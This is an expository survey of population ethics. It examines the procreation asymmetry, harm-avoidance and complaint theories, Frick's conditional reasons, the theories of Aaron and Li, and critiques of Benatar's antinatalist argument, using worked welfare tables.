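Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, distinguish two kinds of harm that can be the basis for a complaint. A person suffers comparative harm if she would have been better off under another option in which she also exists. She suffers existential harm if her life is miserable and she would not have existed under another option. "Harm" is a technical term here, since even someone with a wonderful life suffers comparative harm if her life could have been better.

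The simplest theory tells us to minimise total harm, measuring each person's harm from the best she could have had. Jacob Ross devised a case that shows what is wrong with it:

| | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | never exists | 9 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Option 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

The theory tells us to choose option 1. Option 2 is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life, but Bob could have had 1,000, so the theory counts his life at 10 as a harm of 990. Yet the only way to spare him that harm without ruining Anne's life is never to create him, which he would have little reason to want.

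Joe Horton (2021) tried to screen out complaints like Bob's. On his theory, you should act so that nobody can reasonably object. A person's objection is reasonable only if an alternative meets four conditions:

1. It would be better for her.
2. It would give a larger total of welfare to the people who exist after your act.
3. It would give the people who exist under the alternative a larger total than your act gives to the people who exist after it.
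4. Nobody could reasonably object to it in turn.

Bob's objection now fails, because option 3 has a far lower total than option 2. Thornley (2023) found in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* that Horton's wording of the third condition, on its most natural reading, permits us to create any number of people at −500 for no gain. Horton told Thornley that he had meant the version given here.

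The clarified theory still has trouble with this case of Thornley's:

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | never exists |
| Option 2 | 49 | 49 |
| Option 3 | never exists | 100 |

Bobby can reasonably object to option 2 because option 3 would give him 100 instead of 49, has a total of 100 instead of 98, and is open to no objection itself. Amy's objection to option 1 is that option 2 would raise her from 1 to 49, but it fails because Bobby's objection has already ruled out option 2 as an alternative. Horton's theory therefore permits options 1 and 3 and forbids option 2, which means that we may create Amy with a barely good life, but may not create her with a far better one alongside Bobby, who would be equally well off.

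This problem, which Thornley calls "improvable-life avoidance", is that a theory tells us not to create people with good lives because those lives could have been better. Horton defends his verdict in a similar case by pointing to a simpler choice between creating nobody, creating Amy at welfare level 1 and creating Amy at level 100. Creating nobody is permissible and creating Amy at level 1 is wrong, so an option can be wrong even though it is worse for no one than a permissible option. That is a fair point against the general principle that such options are never wrong, but as Thornley replies, it does not make Horton's verdict any easier to believe.

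In Abelard Podgorski's theory, a created person's happiness plays part of the role of gratitude. He compares options two at a time. People who exist in both can complain about the one in which they are worse off, and miserable people who exist in only one can complain about that one. Happy people who exist in only one cannot demand to exist, but their happiness *answers* complaints by others. One option defeats another if it leaves less unanswered complaint. It "covers" the other if it also defeats everything that the other defeats, and we may choose any option that no other option covers.

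Thornley's example begins with two options. Amy can have 100, or Amy can have 0 while Bobby exists at 2. Amy's complaint against the second option has a strength of 100, Bobby's happiness answers 2 of that, and the remaining 98 is enough to make the option wrong. Now add the possibility of creating only Bobby, at 1:

- Amy at 100 still defeats Amy at 0 with Bobby at 2.
- Amy at 0 with Bobby at 2 defeats Bobby alone at 1, because Bobby would be one unit better off.
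- Amy at 100 does not defeat Bobby alone at 1, because nobody exists in both and nobody is miserable.

Amy at 100 no longer covers the option that leaves her at 0, because that option now defeats another option that Amy at 100 does not. Podgorski's theory therefore permits us to take away everything good in Amy's life, merely because we could have given Bobby a life slightly worse than the mediocre one he gets. Thornley calls this "impairable-life acceptance". Complaint theorists should find it especially hard to accept, because Amy's complaint is so strong and Bobby's happiness does so little to answer it.

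### The Parent Trap

Actualists have also revised their theory, and they too have trouble with three-option cases. Caspar Hare suggested judging each act by the welfare of those who would exist if we performed it. This makes it wrong to create Eve at −10 whether or not we actually create her. Jack Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* (2021), starts from a case in which we could create a happy woman named Joy by pressing a button, and morality seems to permit us not to press it. He holds that if any option is best both for the people who actually exist and for those who would exist if we chose it, only such options are permissible.

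In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek test these theories using the case of Wilma, who has a genetic disease. If she has a child, Pebbles, without treatment, Wilma will be happier but Pebbles will be miserable. A cure would give Pebbles a happy life but would be a heavy burden on Wilma.

| | Wilma | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | never exists |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
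| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

Hare's rule rules out staying childless, because then only Wilma's own welfare counts, and she could have had 12 by creating a miserable child. It also rules out having Pebbles without the cure, since the two of them would have a total of 11 when they could have had 12. The rule permits only having Pebbles with the cure. So Wilma has to have a child and fall from 10 to 2 because of an option that she must not take anyway. A view friendly to the Asymmetry should let her stay childless.

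Spencer offered two ways to complete his theory for cases where no option passes his test, and neither permits Wilma to stay childless. Under the first, if she stays childless, everything she could have done is wrong. The second requires her to minimise regret, meaning the amount by which she could have done better for the people who would exist given her choice. Her regret is 2 if she stays childless, 1 if she has Pebbles without the cure and 0 if she takes the cure, so again she must take it.

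The same trap arises whenever having the child and treating it worse would leave the parent better off than staying childless, and the child would gain more from better treatment than the parent would lose by providing it. Campbell and Kaczmarek imagine a couple who would enjoy raising a child but could send it to relatives in a richer country, where it would do much better. On these theories, the couple must have the child and send it away rather than stay childless.

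One might reply that Wilma can stay childless because people may give extra weight to their own interests. Campbell and Kaczmarek answer that if you are the one choosing, and Wilma is a stranger, it still seems permissible to leave her at 10 and not create Pebbles. They also try two new versions of Spencer's theory that avoid this problem, but both allow Wilma to create someone with a welfare of −1,000 in order to raise her own from 10 to 11.

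Theories that count harms handle Wilma's case much better. Staying childless involves 2 units of harm, having Pebbles without the cure involves 11, and taking the cure involves 10. These theories therefore permit Wilma to stay childless, as defenders of the Asymmetry want.

### Four bad results to choose from

Campbell and Kaczmarek's 2026 paper is about these harm-based theories, and its conclusion is far more general than a counterexample to Horton or Podgorski. They call something a harm-avoidance theory if it implies that an option is permissible whenever it results in no comparative or existential harm. (They set aside choices between creating different people, along with promises, special obligations and the like.) They then consider an existing or future person, Ella, and a large number of other people, n, who may or may not exist:

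| | Ella | Each of n others |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −9 | never exists |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose only options 1 and 3 are available. Option 1 harms nobody, because Ella exists either way and does better under it. So we may choose option 1, and option 3 is not required.
2. Adding option 2 should not make option 3 required. Ella is the only person whom option 1 now harms, and option 3 is even worse for her.
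3. If at least one of the three options is permissible, then it must be permissible to choose option 1 or option 2.
4. It cannot be option 1, where everyone who exists is miserable. Under option 2, Ella would be happy and so would everyone else.
5. It cannot be option 2 either, if there are enough others and they could have been sufficiently better off. Each of them loses 999 units, and we can make both their number and their loss as large as we like.

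These steps contradict each other, so a harm-avoidance theory has to accept at least one of four results:

- It can require us to give someone a worse life to avoid giving that same person a less bad one. Ella must have −10 because −9 would harm her.
- It can permit an outcome in which everyone who exists is miserable, when everyone could have been happy instead.
- It can permit an option that inflicts arbitrarily more harm on each of arbitrarily many more people than any alternative does.
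- It can imply that there are moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong.

Horton's theory has the second result, even if there is only one other person, Fred. Fred can reasonably object to option 2 because option 3 gives a larger total, so Ella cannot use option 2 as grounds for objecting to option 1. Michael McDermott's theory has the same result because it lets people object only if the alternative they prefer involves less total harm. Option 2 harms Fred by 999, while option 1 harms Ella by 10, so Ella must put up with −9.

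A defender might accept the first result by arguing that the others' happiness helps to justify harming Ella, even though we need not promote it. Campbell and Kaczmarek test this reply with a case in which Georgia could have 101 if we also created Hank at −1,000. If we don't create Hank, Georgia has 100, and we can either create nobody or create Irving at 1,000. Both of these options harm Georgia by one unit, but only the second has Irving's happiness to justify it. The reply therefore requires us to create Irving when his happiness is the only difference between the two options, which contradicts the Asymmetry.

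They think the third result is the least costly. A defender could say that preventing harm to necessary people always takes priority over preventing comparative harm to contingent people with good lives. But suppose Josie can have a welfare level of 100 alone, 101 alongside many people at 1, or 99 alongside the same people at 99. The priority rule requires the second option, which spares Josie a loss of two units but leaves everyone else with a life barely worth living.

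Strictly speaking, the proof applies only to harm-avoidance theories, but Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that it threatens the Asymmetry itself. Step 1 needs only the claim that we do not have to make a miserable person worse off in order to create happy people. If we need not create happy people even when doing so makes nobody worse off, it is hard to see how we could have to when it makes Ella worse off. Total utilitarians deny step 1 and say that we must lower Ella from −9 to −10 for the sake of the others. This is unpleasant, but because it lets thousands of people exist at 1,000, some readers will think it the least bad option.

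### Futures with room for improvement

Complaint theories can prohibit creating a large future, rather than merely permit us to forgo it, because almost every life in that future could have gone better. This problem would not arise if the only options were a perfect future and none.

In a scaled-up version of Ross's case, ten billion people are alive and can bring about 10^17 more. If they stay on Earth, they live at level 1. If they settle space, they and all the newcomers live at level 10. They could also settle space in a way that lowered their own level to −2,000 and gave each newcomer an extra millionth of a unit. Because of this third option, ordinary settlement leaves each newcomer a millionth of a unit worse off than they could have been, which adds up to 10^11 units of harm. Staying on Earth does only 9 × 10^10 units of harm, all to existing people, and the third option does about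 2 × 10^13. A theory that minimises total harm therefore requires humanity to stay on Earth, even though everyone alive then loses nine-tenths of the welfare they would have had under ordinary settlement.

Horton's theory avoids that verdict but not a related one. Suppose existing people have three options. If they stay, they have a welfare of 1. If they settle space, they can choose a plan that gives both them and the newcomers 49, or one that gives them 0 and the same newcomers 100. The newcomers can reasonably object to the plan that gives everyone 49, but nobody can reasonably object to the other two options. The theory therefore permits humanity to forgo creating future people, or to sacrifice itself so that they have 100, but forbids it to create a very good future that would benefit everyone alive.

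Giving existing people absolute priority leads to the opposite extreme. In Josie's case on this scale, ten billion existing people would be obliged to choose a welfare level of 101 for themselves instead of 99, even though this would leave 10^17 others at 1 instead of 99.

In the simplest form of the view Roberts (2025) defends in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, adding people leaves an outcome exactly as good as before only if no other available outcome would be better for the added people. She allows that this condition can be relaxed, but argues that without some such restriction, neutrality about added people is defeated by an objection from the philosopher John Broome. On her view, adding happy people can therefore make things worse even if it is worse for nobody. The restriction is sensible for a couple who could easily give a child a better start. For a civilisation, however,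 the strict condition would hardly ever hold, so neutrality would hardly ever apply to the choices between futures that people actually face.

The non-identity problem limits these complaints. Future people can complain about a policy only if *they* would have been better off under another one, so their complaints will mainly concern choices made shortly before their birth or during their lives. They may have no complaint about decisions made centuries earlier, no matter how much happier a different population would have been.

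## Conditional reasons: a duty only to those we create

In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), Frick argues that our reasons to make people happy are conditional on those people existing, and that having a child is like making a promise in this respect. He therefore rejects total utilitarianism's assumption that if a person's welfare counts, we have a reason to make that welfare exist. Presentism, necessitarianism and actualism keep this assumption and try to deliver the Asymmetry by limiting whose welfare counts. Frick thinks they change the wrong part of total utilitarianism.

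### Promises and oxygen masks

Suppose you are deciding whether to promise a neighbour that you will walk her dog tomorrow. If you know you will be away, you have a reason not to promise. But being free tomorrow gives you no reason to make the promise, even though you could keep it, and people don't generally make promises just to increase the number that are kept.

Frick explains this with what he calls a normative standard. If you made the promise, your neighbour would have a claim on you, and you would meet the standard by walking the dog or fail it by staying at home. You have a reason to avoid failing it. But if you never promise, the standard does not apply, and as far as promising is concerned, that is just as good as meeting it.

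Self-interested reasons can work the same way. A climber on Everest needs a working oxygen mask. Not having one is a reason to stay off the mountain, but having one is not a reason to climb it.

Frick thinks that creating a person brings into force a standard that the person's life should be worth living. A miserable life fails this standard, a happy life meets it, and if we create nobody, it does not apply. This matches the Asymmetry exactly, which is perhaps a reason for suspicion. Frick admits that standards are themselves asymmetrical, because failing one counts against an act but meeting one does not count in favour of it. Without an independent argument that happiness gives us no reason to create people, he would be assuming his conclusion.

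### Caring about people and promoting welfare

The independent argument begins with an objection to utilitarianism. If the right response to something valuable is to promote it, we should increase it among those who can already have it and also create others who can have it. Frick thinks this is absurd in the case of justice, because we ought to treat one another justly but have no reason to create people so that they can do the same. If we had such a reason, no society could be perfectly just, because it could always add more people.

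Frick thinks that promoting welfare in this way treats people as interchangeable containers for it. We can promote wisdom or the existence of bears, but it makes little sense to talk of promoting a particular person. We can instead love, respect or look after that person. He thinks welfare matters because people matter, and that utilitarians mistakenly reverse this order.

His argument, applied to Eve, whom we could create at +10, has five steps:

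1. Eve's welfare matters only because Eve matters.
2. Eve matters because of properties she has, such as the capacity to choose her own ends.
3. In a world where Eve never exists, she has no properties.
4. In that world, therefore, it is of no moral concern that Eve is not happy.
5. If her possible happiness gave us a reason to create her, our failure to do so *would* be of moral concern. So it gives us no such reason.

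### One principle and two rules

Frick expresses the standard for created lives as a conditional reason: we have a reason to ensure that (if we create a person, that person's life is worth living). Philosophers call this "wide scope" because the reason applies to the whole conditional in brackets. In the narrow-scope version, if we create a person, *then* we have a reason to make that person's life worth living. We would have that reason only if we created the person, so it could not count against creating a miserable one. It would also give parents whose child had an incurable and agonising disease a reason to do something impossible.

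To get practical instructions from the wide-scope principle, Frick uses two rules, developed from work by the philosopher Patricia Greenspan:

- If we can no longer avoid its being true that we create the person, we have a reason to make the person's life worth living.
- If we cannot make the person's life worth living, we have a reason not to create the person.

The second rule gives us a reason not to create Eve at −10, since we can satisfy it only by not creating her. But no rule gives us a reason to create her at +10. The first rule applies only after we have created her, and then it gives us a reason to look after her.

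Frick's rules require that something be unavoidable because looser rules would create reasons too easily. Suppose we have a reason to ensure that if we have a goal, we take the means to it. If merely having the goal were enough to give us a reason to take the means, a burglar would have a reason to buy a crowbar. On Frick's rules he does not, since he can still give up burglary.

This caution has a drawback. In *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, a critical study of the theory, Aaron (2022) notes that the reason against creating a miserable person follows only if the misery is unalterable. Surely it should be enough that we can foresee the misery.

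Lives at +1 and +100 satisfy the principle equally, so Frick adds that if we are going to create someone, we have a reason to make that person's life as good as possible. This reason is "contrastive", meaning it favours the better life over the worse one without favouring either over creating nobody. He extends the idea to choices between different possible people.

An empty universe satisfies the principle automatically, because nobody in it has a life that falls short. A universe with 10^38 happy people satisfies it equally well. So humanity would not violate the principle by never settling the stars. Frick needs a further premise to show that nothing would be *lost*, which he calls the biconditional buck-passing view. On this view, how outcomes compare in value depends on our reasons, under certain conditions, for bringing about one rather than another. Most consequentialists would reject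 this premise because they think that reasons depend on value.

Frick argues separately that defenders of the Asymmetry can care about humanity's long-term survival, because humanity may be valuable in itself. Like the values Knutsson listed, this one would not obviously give us reason to create trillions of people.

### The step that Bykvist and Campbell reject

In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Krister Bykvist and Tim Campbell (2025) argue that Frick's explanation fails before he gets to conditionals, and that it relies on a further asymmetry he leaves unexplained. They reject the move from "this reason is grounded in Eve" to "this reason exists only if Eve does".

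Frick's account has trouble with misery. Our reason not to create Eve at −10 is also grounded in Eve. If it existed only when she did, it would vanish once we decided not to create her, which is the kind of result that leads Frick to reject actualism. So he has to say that the reason exists whether or not Eve ever does. But then a reason can be grounded in a person without depending on that person's existence, and Frick needs to explain why our reasons to make people happy do depend on it. Simply asserting that they do would restate the Asymmetry without explaining it.

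Frick replies by distinguishing the world we are in from the world we are judging. From a world without Eve, he says, we can have a reason on her behalf *against* a world in which she suffers, because she exists in that other world. Chappell points out that someone could equally say we have a reason on her behalf *in favour of* a world in which she flourishes, because she exists in that world too. Chappell complains that Frick considers only reasons to lament what happens to people, not reasons to welcome it.

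A defender could fall back on the fifth step of Frick's argument. There, as in Bennett's rule, the test of a supposed reason is who will exist if we ignore it. That test counts Eve's misery but not her happiness.

However, we could equally test a reason by asking what happens if we *act* on it. If we create a happy Eve, somebody has benefited, whereas if we avoid creating a miserable Eve, we have spared nobody. This test would give us a reason to create happy people and no reason to avoid creating miserable ones. Hardly anyone would accept that result, but Frick needs to explain why his test is the right one, and the people who find his test obviously right will mostly be those who already accept the Asymmetry.

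The conditional principle does not settle the matter either. Aaron constructs a mirror image of it, on which we have a reason to make it *false* that (if we create a person, we do not make that person happy). This conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so we can comply only by creating someone happy.

| | Frick's principle | Aaron's mirror image |
|---|---|---|
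| Create nobody | satisfied | not satisfied |
| Create Eve at +10 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Create Eve at −10 | not satisfied | not satisfied |

Aaron, who does not endorse the mirror image, argues that both principles have the same logical structure and mention the same people, yet an empty universe satisfies Frick's perfectly and violates the mirror image for every happy person who could have lived in it. The choice between them must therefore rest on something else. Bykvist and Campbell likewise conclude that the wide-scope principle does not help to explain the Asymmetry.

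### Are people like promises?

That leaves the analogy with promises, which Aaron thinks a utilitarian can easily explain. Suppose you are going to bring your friend some cookies. Promising to do so beforehand ordinarily adds nothing, because your friend gets the cookies either way. But breaking a promise disappoints people and erodes trust. So a kept promise has zero value and a broken one has negative value, and someone who wants to promote value will avoid breaking promises but won't try to make more promises just to keep them. A happy life is different because it contains a great deal that is good for the person who lives it.

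He finds the analogy with justice no more helpful. It needs to explain why we should add happiness to existing lives but need not create new happy lives, and there may be no such contrast with justice. We have a reason to give a happy person five more happy years, but no reason to give people five more years merely so that they can keep treating each other justly.

Chappell finds the comparison with promises offensive as well as weak. If a promise can at best avoid being broken, then on Frick's analogy a human life can at best avoid being bad, so people would have a moral downside and no upside. Frick can answer that this confuses the value of people with our reasons for creating them. He thinks people matter a great deal once they exist, and he sets no upper limit on how well we have reason to want their lives to go. He can also accept that a happy life is good for the person who has it.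 But accepting this weakens the analogy, since we have no reason to make a promise just to keep it precisely because a kept promise adds nothing good. Frick still has to explain why we have no reason to create a happy life if that life is good for someone.

Chappell also thinks that Frick, in objecting to treating people as containers, confuses caring about individuals for their own sake with caring about them only on condition that they exist. A utilitarian can value Adam's welfare and Eve's welfare separately, and so regret Eve's death even if Adam comes into existence to replace her. This utilitarian does not treat people as interchangeable, but may still think that Eve's possible happiness is a reason to create her. If Chappell is right, we can accept all of Frick's objections to treating people as containers and still reject conditional reasons.

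A defender might reply that we cannot create people for their own sake, because before we act nobody exists for whose sake we could act. Aaron distinguishes two senses of the phrase. In a thin sense, acting for Eve's sake means acting because of what would be good or bad for her, so we can create a happy Eve for her sake. In a thicker sense, it presupposes that Eve already exists, as when you do something for a friend. But in that sense we also cannot refrain from creating a *miserable* Eve for her sake. The reply works only if some sense of the phrase covers misery but excludes happiness, and neither of these does.

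### Aaron's "Less Bad Theory"

Aaron does not oppose the Asymmetry. A year after criticising Frick, he proposed a simpler explanation of it in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron 2023). On this account, we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them. We therefore have a reason not to create Eve at −10 and no reason to create her at +10.

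Taken alone, this would also imply that we have no reason to make existing people happier. Aaron avoids this implication by counting unfulfilled potential among the bad things that can befall someone. A five-year-old left by brain damage with the pleasures of a contented dog has suffered a terrible misfortune, even if the child never feels it as one, while the dog has not. Aaron measures potential by what members of a person's kind can achieve, so a human born with an incurable disease is unfortunate even if that person could never have had a better life.

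The same idea applies to Clare's choice. A child who lives to forty leaves more of the human potential unfulfilled than one who lives to eighty, so Clare has a reason to wait. Aaron supports the idea with another case. We could create a thousand crabs, each with four years of mild pleasure, or a thousand humans confined to the same experiences. The total pleasure is equal, but it seems wrong to choose the humans.

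Since every life contains something bad, the theory seems to give us a reason against having any child, with nothing to outweigh it. Aaron answers that good things can *justify* bad ones without giving us a reason to bring about either, just as a lamppost can stop a dog tied to it from running away without pulling the dog in the opposite direction. McMahan had objected that it would be arbitrary to say this only about procreation. Aaron applies the claim generally, holding that good things never directly give us moral reasons, even when we are dealing with existing people.

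The theory avoids the faulty step in Frick's argument because it does not derive the Asymmetry from the fact that people matter. It starts from a broader asymmetry between good and bad, which we can test on people who already exist. A difficult case for the theory is someone who has lived 150 happy and virtuous years and could have five more. Do we have a reason to provide them? Aaron suggests, as the Epicureans and Stoics believed, that lasting longer may not improve a life this good. Otherwise, he says, any life, however good, would leave some potential unfulfilled.

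If some potential always remains, any happiness that an existing person lacks can count as a misfortune, but the happiness Eve would have had counts for nothing if she never exists. This difference is very close to what Frick was trying to explain, and anyone who doubted it in his theory will doubt it here. Chappell's charge also applies fully, since on Aaron's theory the good in a life never directly gives us a reason to do anything.

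### The Foreseen Value Asymmetry

Li makes a different proposal in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, and looks for the same pattern outside ethics. Suppose Mary could try a new drug that would leave her with an intense daily craving for it. If she could not afford a supply, she would have a reason not to try it. If she had a free supply for life, her craving would always be satisfied, but that seems to be no reason to acquire the craving. Similarly, Jane believes whatever a certain author writes and is thinking of buying his book about how much clouds weigh. She has a reason not to buy the book if it is wrong, but no particular reason to buy it if it is right, unless she cares how much clouds weigh.

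Li sets Frick's theory aside because a craving or a belief has no dignity or moral status, so an explanation based on the importance of persons cannot cover all three cases. His own explanation has two parts. One is a version of actualism about value, on which only actual people count when we compare outcomes. The comparison can therefore change with what we do. Suppose we can create Bing at 100, create him at −100 or not create him, and nobody else is affected:

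| What we actually do | A world with happy Bing, compared with one without him | A world with miserable Bing, compared with one without him |
|---|---|---|
| Create nobody | equally good | equally good |
| Create Bing, happy or miserable | better | worse |

The other part is the Foreseen Value Asymmetry. If an act would make things worse if we did it, we have a reason against it, even if we never do it. But if an act would make things better only if we did it, that gives us no reason to do it. So we have a reason not to create a miserable Bing, but no reason to create a happy one. Li's view improves on simple actualism here because these reasons stay the same whatever we choose.

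Unlike Aaron, Li argues for the asymmetry on which the theory rests. If creating Bing makes his happiness count, and his happiness then justifies creating him, we have manufactured our own justification, which Li compares to money laundering. Reasons *against* acting don't raise this worry, just as it is dangerous to let a government agency authorise its own activities but harmless to let it restrict them.

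The argument works only for someone who already thinks that the value of Bing's happiness depends on our choice. A total utilitarian thinks that the world with happy Bing is better whatever we do, so there is nothing to launder. The parallels are also open to challenge. Aaron remarks that if learning an instrument would be good for a child, we have a reason to awaken the desire to play. Li can reply that this reason comes from the value of music, not from satisfying the desire. But a critic can then say that a happy life, too, is valuable in more ways than a satisfied craving for a drug.

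Li's principle may also face the objection that Campbell and Kaczmarek raise against other theories related to actualism. If we rank outcomes by the total welfare of actual people, Wilma has a reason against every option except taking the cure and having Pebbles, as she does under Hare's rule. Li does not say how to combine reasons when there are three options, and a fuller theory might let Wilma stay childless.

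Li's actualism also has an odd implication for forgone futures. If humanity leaves the supercluster empty, the outcome is no worse than a full one. If humanity fills it with happy people, the outcome is better than an empty one, and those people can reasonably be glad that they exist. Li counts it as an advantage that we can be glad of a happy life once it exists without regretting one that never does. But on this view, whether an empty supercluster would be a loss depends on whether we leave it empty.

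## Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm

Frick, Aaron and Li all think that we may create happy people, and they try to explain why we need not. The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks that we should not. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence harms everyone, including people who are very glad to be alive, and that having children is wrong, a position called antinatalism. If Benatar is right, the people who would have lived in a forgone future have, loosely speaking, been spared a harm.

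The Asymmetry treats miserable lives differently from happy ones. Benatar makes a similar distinction inside every life, between its pains and its pleasures.

### Four claims and a table

The argument begins with four claims, in which pain and pleasure stand for harms and benefits of every kind:

1. When someone feels pain, that is bad.
2. When someone feels pleasure, that is good.
3. When pain is absent, that is good, even if there is nobody to benefit from it.
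4. When pleasure is absent, that is not bad, except where someone misses out on it.

Benatar uses them to compare two scenarios, one in which a person, X, exists and one in which X never does.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present (bad) | absent (good) |
| Pleasure | present (good) | absent (not bad) |

In the first row, never existing has an advantage, because X avoids pain. In the second row, Benatar holds that existing has no advantage, because if X never exists, the absence of pleasure deprives nobody. So never existing is better for X in one way and worse in none, and he concludes that it is better overall.

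Benatar's conclusion does not depend on how much pain or pleasure a life contains. Brill (2012), in *Sick and Healthy*, remarks that the argument seems to make a life a net harm even if the only bad thing in it is a single pin-prick. David Boonin, another critic, imagines a Lucky Child with a million units of pleasure and only a hundred of pain. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), Benatar answers that this child may be luckier than other children but is still not lucky enough. He exempts only a life with no pain, which he considers neither a harm nor a benefit.

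In the table, Benatar uses "not bad" to mean that the absence of X's pleasure is *no worse than* its presence. Readers can easily take it to mean instead that absent pleasure has a value of zero and present pleasure a positive value, which would give existing an advantage in the second row. On Benatar's reading, the conclusion follows fairly directly, at least if we can add up the rows as he does. But the fourth claim is then very strong and needs a lot of support, because it means that nothing good in a life can ever be an advantage of having that life over never existing.

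He also makes the comparison from the point of view of X's own interests. Draper points out in *Benatar and Beyond* (2023) that Benatar neither affirms nor denies that a very happy life makes the *world* better. So even if his argument succeeds, someone could accept that an empty supercluster is no worse for anyone and still think it worse than a full one. To rule this out, Benatar would need the person-affecting restriction as well.

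### The absent people on Mars

Benatar supports his four claims by arguing that they are the best explanation of four judgments that most of us already make:

- We have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to avoid having a child because the child would suffer.
- We can regret creating a suffering child for the child's sake, but if we fail to create a happy child, we cannot regret it for that child's sake.
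- We are rightly sad about people who suffer far away, but we need not mourn the happy people who are absent from uninhabited islands and planets.

The first of the four asymmetries is the Asymmetry itself, so anyone who accepts another explanation of it has less need of Benatar's. Benatar replies that an alternative should explain all four. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested that our reasons not to cause suffering are stronger than our reasons to cause happiness. Draper objects that this does not explain why we have much more reason to give an existing person decades of happiness than to create someone who would enjoy decades of it. Draper is right, but McMahan's distinction between comparative and noncomparative benefits also explains this difference, and McMahan still counts a happy life as a benefit.

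It is also doubtful how widely people share these judgments. When David Spurrett observed that people do talk of having children for the children's sake, Benatar replied that people untrained in these matters say many strange things, and that people also address the dead in eulogies. He may be right about eulogies, but the reply is risky because his own argument appeals to common judgments. Most participants in Spears's survey counted a child's happiness as a reason to have the child.

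The fourth judgment matters most for futures that never come about. Benatar notes that most people never think about the absent lives on Mars. If nobody grieves for those lives, perhaps we shouldn't grieve for the people who would have lived in a distant supercluster had humanity settled it.

But the judgment compares people who exist and suffer with people who do not exist. Everyone agrees that actual suffering is bad, so our sadness about it is not evidence for the third claim, which is about suffering that never happens. Kazez (2010), in *should we aim for extinction*, argues that a better test would compare the pleasure missing from Mars with the pain missing from Mars, and observes that nobody feels glad about the missing pain either. When Kazez asked people at the dinner table to put a number on each absence, the first to answer gave both a zero.

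Benatar could reply that absent pain can be better than the pain there would otherwise have been, even if no one is glad about it. But absent pleasure can likewise be worse without our feeling sad about it, so the fact that we don't mourn for Martians no longer supports the fourth claim.

Benatar has another example that does not depend on gladness. He describes an imaginary kind of being, a "shmerson", who would get a great deal of pleasure from putting fingers in ears. There are no shmersons, and Benatar doubts that this makes things any worse. Many readers will agree, but the pleasure he has chosen sounds worthless. It is harder to be sure that the absence of beings who would love one another and compose symphonies makes things no worse.

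There is some reason to think these judgments carry over to empty galaxies. On the total view, the emptiness of nearly every planet is already an immense shortfall in value, yet hardly anyone considers it a tragedy. And if the absence of one Martian is no loss, the absence of a whole galaxy of people is no loss either, because any number of zeros adds up to zero.

Our feelings about Mars are poor evidence that the figure is zero. Grief usually has an object, and we have no one in particular to grieve for on Mars. Nobody decided that Mars should be empty, either, whereas a forgone future is one that people prevent. Chappell's apple case includes such a decision, because eating the apple would prevent the distant colonists from existing. They are as merely possible as the Martians, but he finds it clear that you have a reason not to eat it. Survey participants who imagined an empty world also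 thought, on average, that adding one happy person would improve it. So someone can feel nothing about Mars and still think, when asked to choose, that its emptiness matters.

### Davina's three possible lives

Suppose we grant Benatar all four claims. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, argues that the conclusion still does not follow, and that Benatar's own view of painless lives shows why. Davina might never exist, or she might live through two periods in either of these ways:

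| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Davina never exists | – | – |
| Mild life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

The problem arises in four steps:

1. The mixed life contains pain, so by Benatar's argument it is worse for Davina than never existing.
2. The mixed life is better for her than the mild one. She gains four units in the first period and loses two in the second.
3. So never existing is better for her than the mild life.
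4. But the mild life contains no pain, and Benatar wrote that we should be "indifferent between such an existence and never existing".

The last two steps contradict each other. Benatar could give up the fourth and say that even a purely pleasant life is a harm, but then it is a mystery what the harm is. Or he could give up the first and admit that a life containing some pain is not always worse than no life. Mogensen recommends the second option, which means abandoning the argument for antinatalism.

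Benatar might instead deny the second step. Replying to a different critic, he suggested that balancing harms against benefits may be reasonable within a life, but that avoiding harm might take priority when we create lives. On that view, an existing Davina should choose the mixed life for herself, but someone deciding which Davina to create should choose the one with the mild life. This is consistent, but it would also mean that we should prefer creating a person who has one minute of faint pleasure and then dies painlessly to creating a person who has eighty blissful years and a pin-prick.

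Brown (2013), in *Reply to Benatar*, uses a simpler case to show that "indifferent" cannot mean "exactly as good". Jemima might never exist, might have some pleasure and no pain, or might have more pleasure and no pain. If both lives are exactly as good for her as never existing, they are exactly as good as each other, so the extra pleasure is worth nothing to her. The natural reply is that painless lives are incommensurate with never existing, meaning that they are neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. But when two things are incommensurate, making one of them a little worse need not make it the worse of the two. This allows for "greedy neutrality", which can cancel bad things, and Benatar's step from the rows of the table to the overall verdict assumes that greedy neutrality does not exist.

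Draper gives a reason to think that Benatar's separate comparisons of pain and pleasure cannot be added up to rank existing against never existing. Jane Doe, for example, would have an exceptionally happy life with some suffering in it. Draper proposes that her pain is bad whether or not she ever exists, while her pleasure has value only if she exists at some time. If so, the standards for ranking the two outcomes depend on which one comes about. Her life ranks as much better than never existing if she exists, but as worse if she never does, because her pain is then still bad and her pleasure has no value.

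Benatar's conclusion follows if we use only the standards that both outcomes share, which means counting Jane's pain and ignoring her pleasure. Draper would apply each set of standards in turn and, since the results conflict, call the outcomes incommensurate. Draper prefers this method mainly because the other implies that coming into existence is a harm even for people with very good lives. That reason will not persuade an antinatalist, but Benatar still needs to show that we should ignore the pleasure, and the table does not show this.

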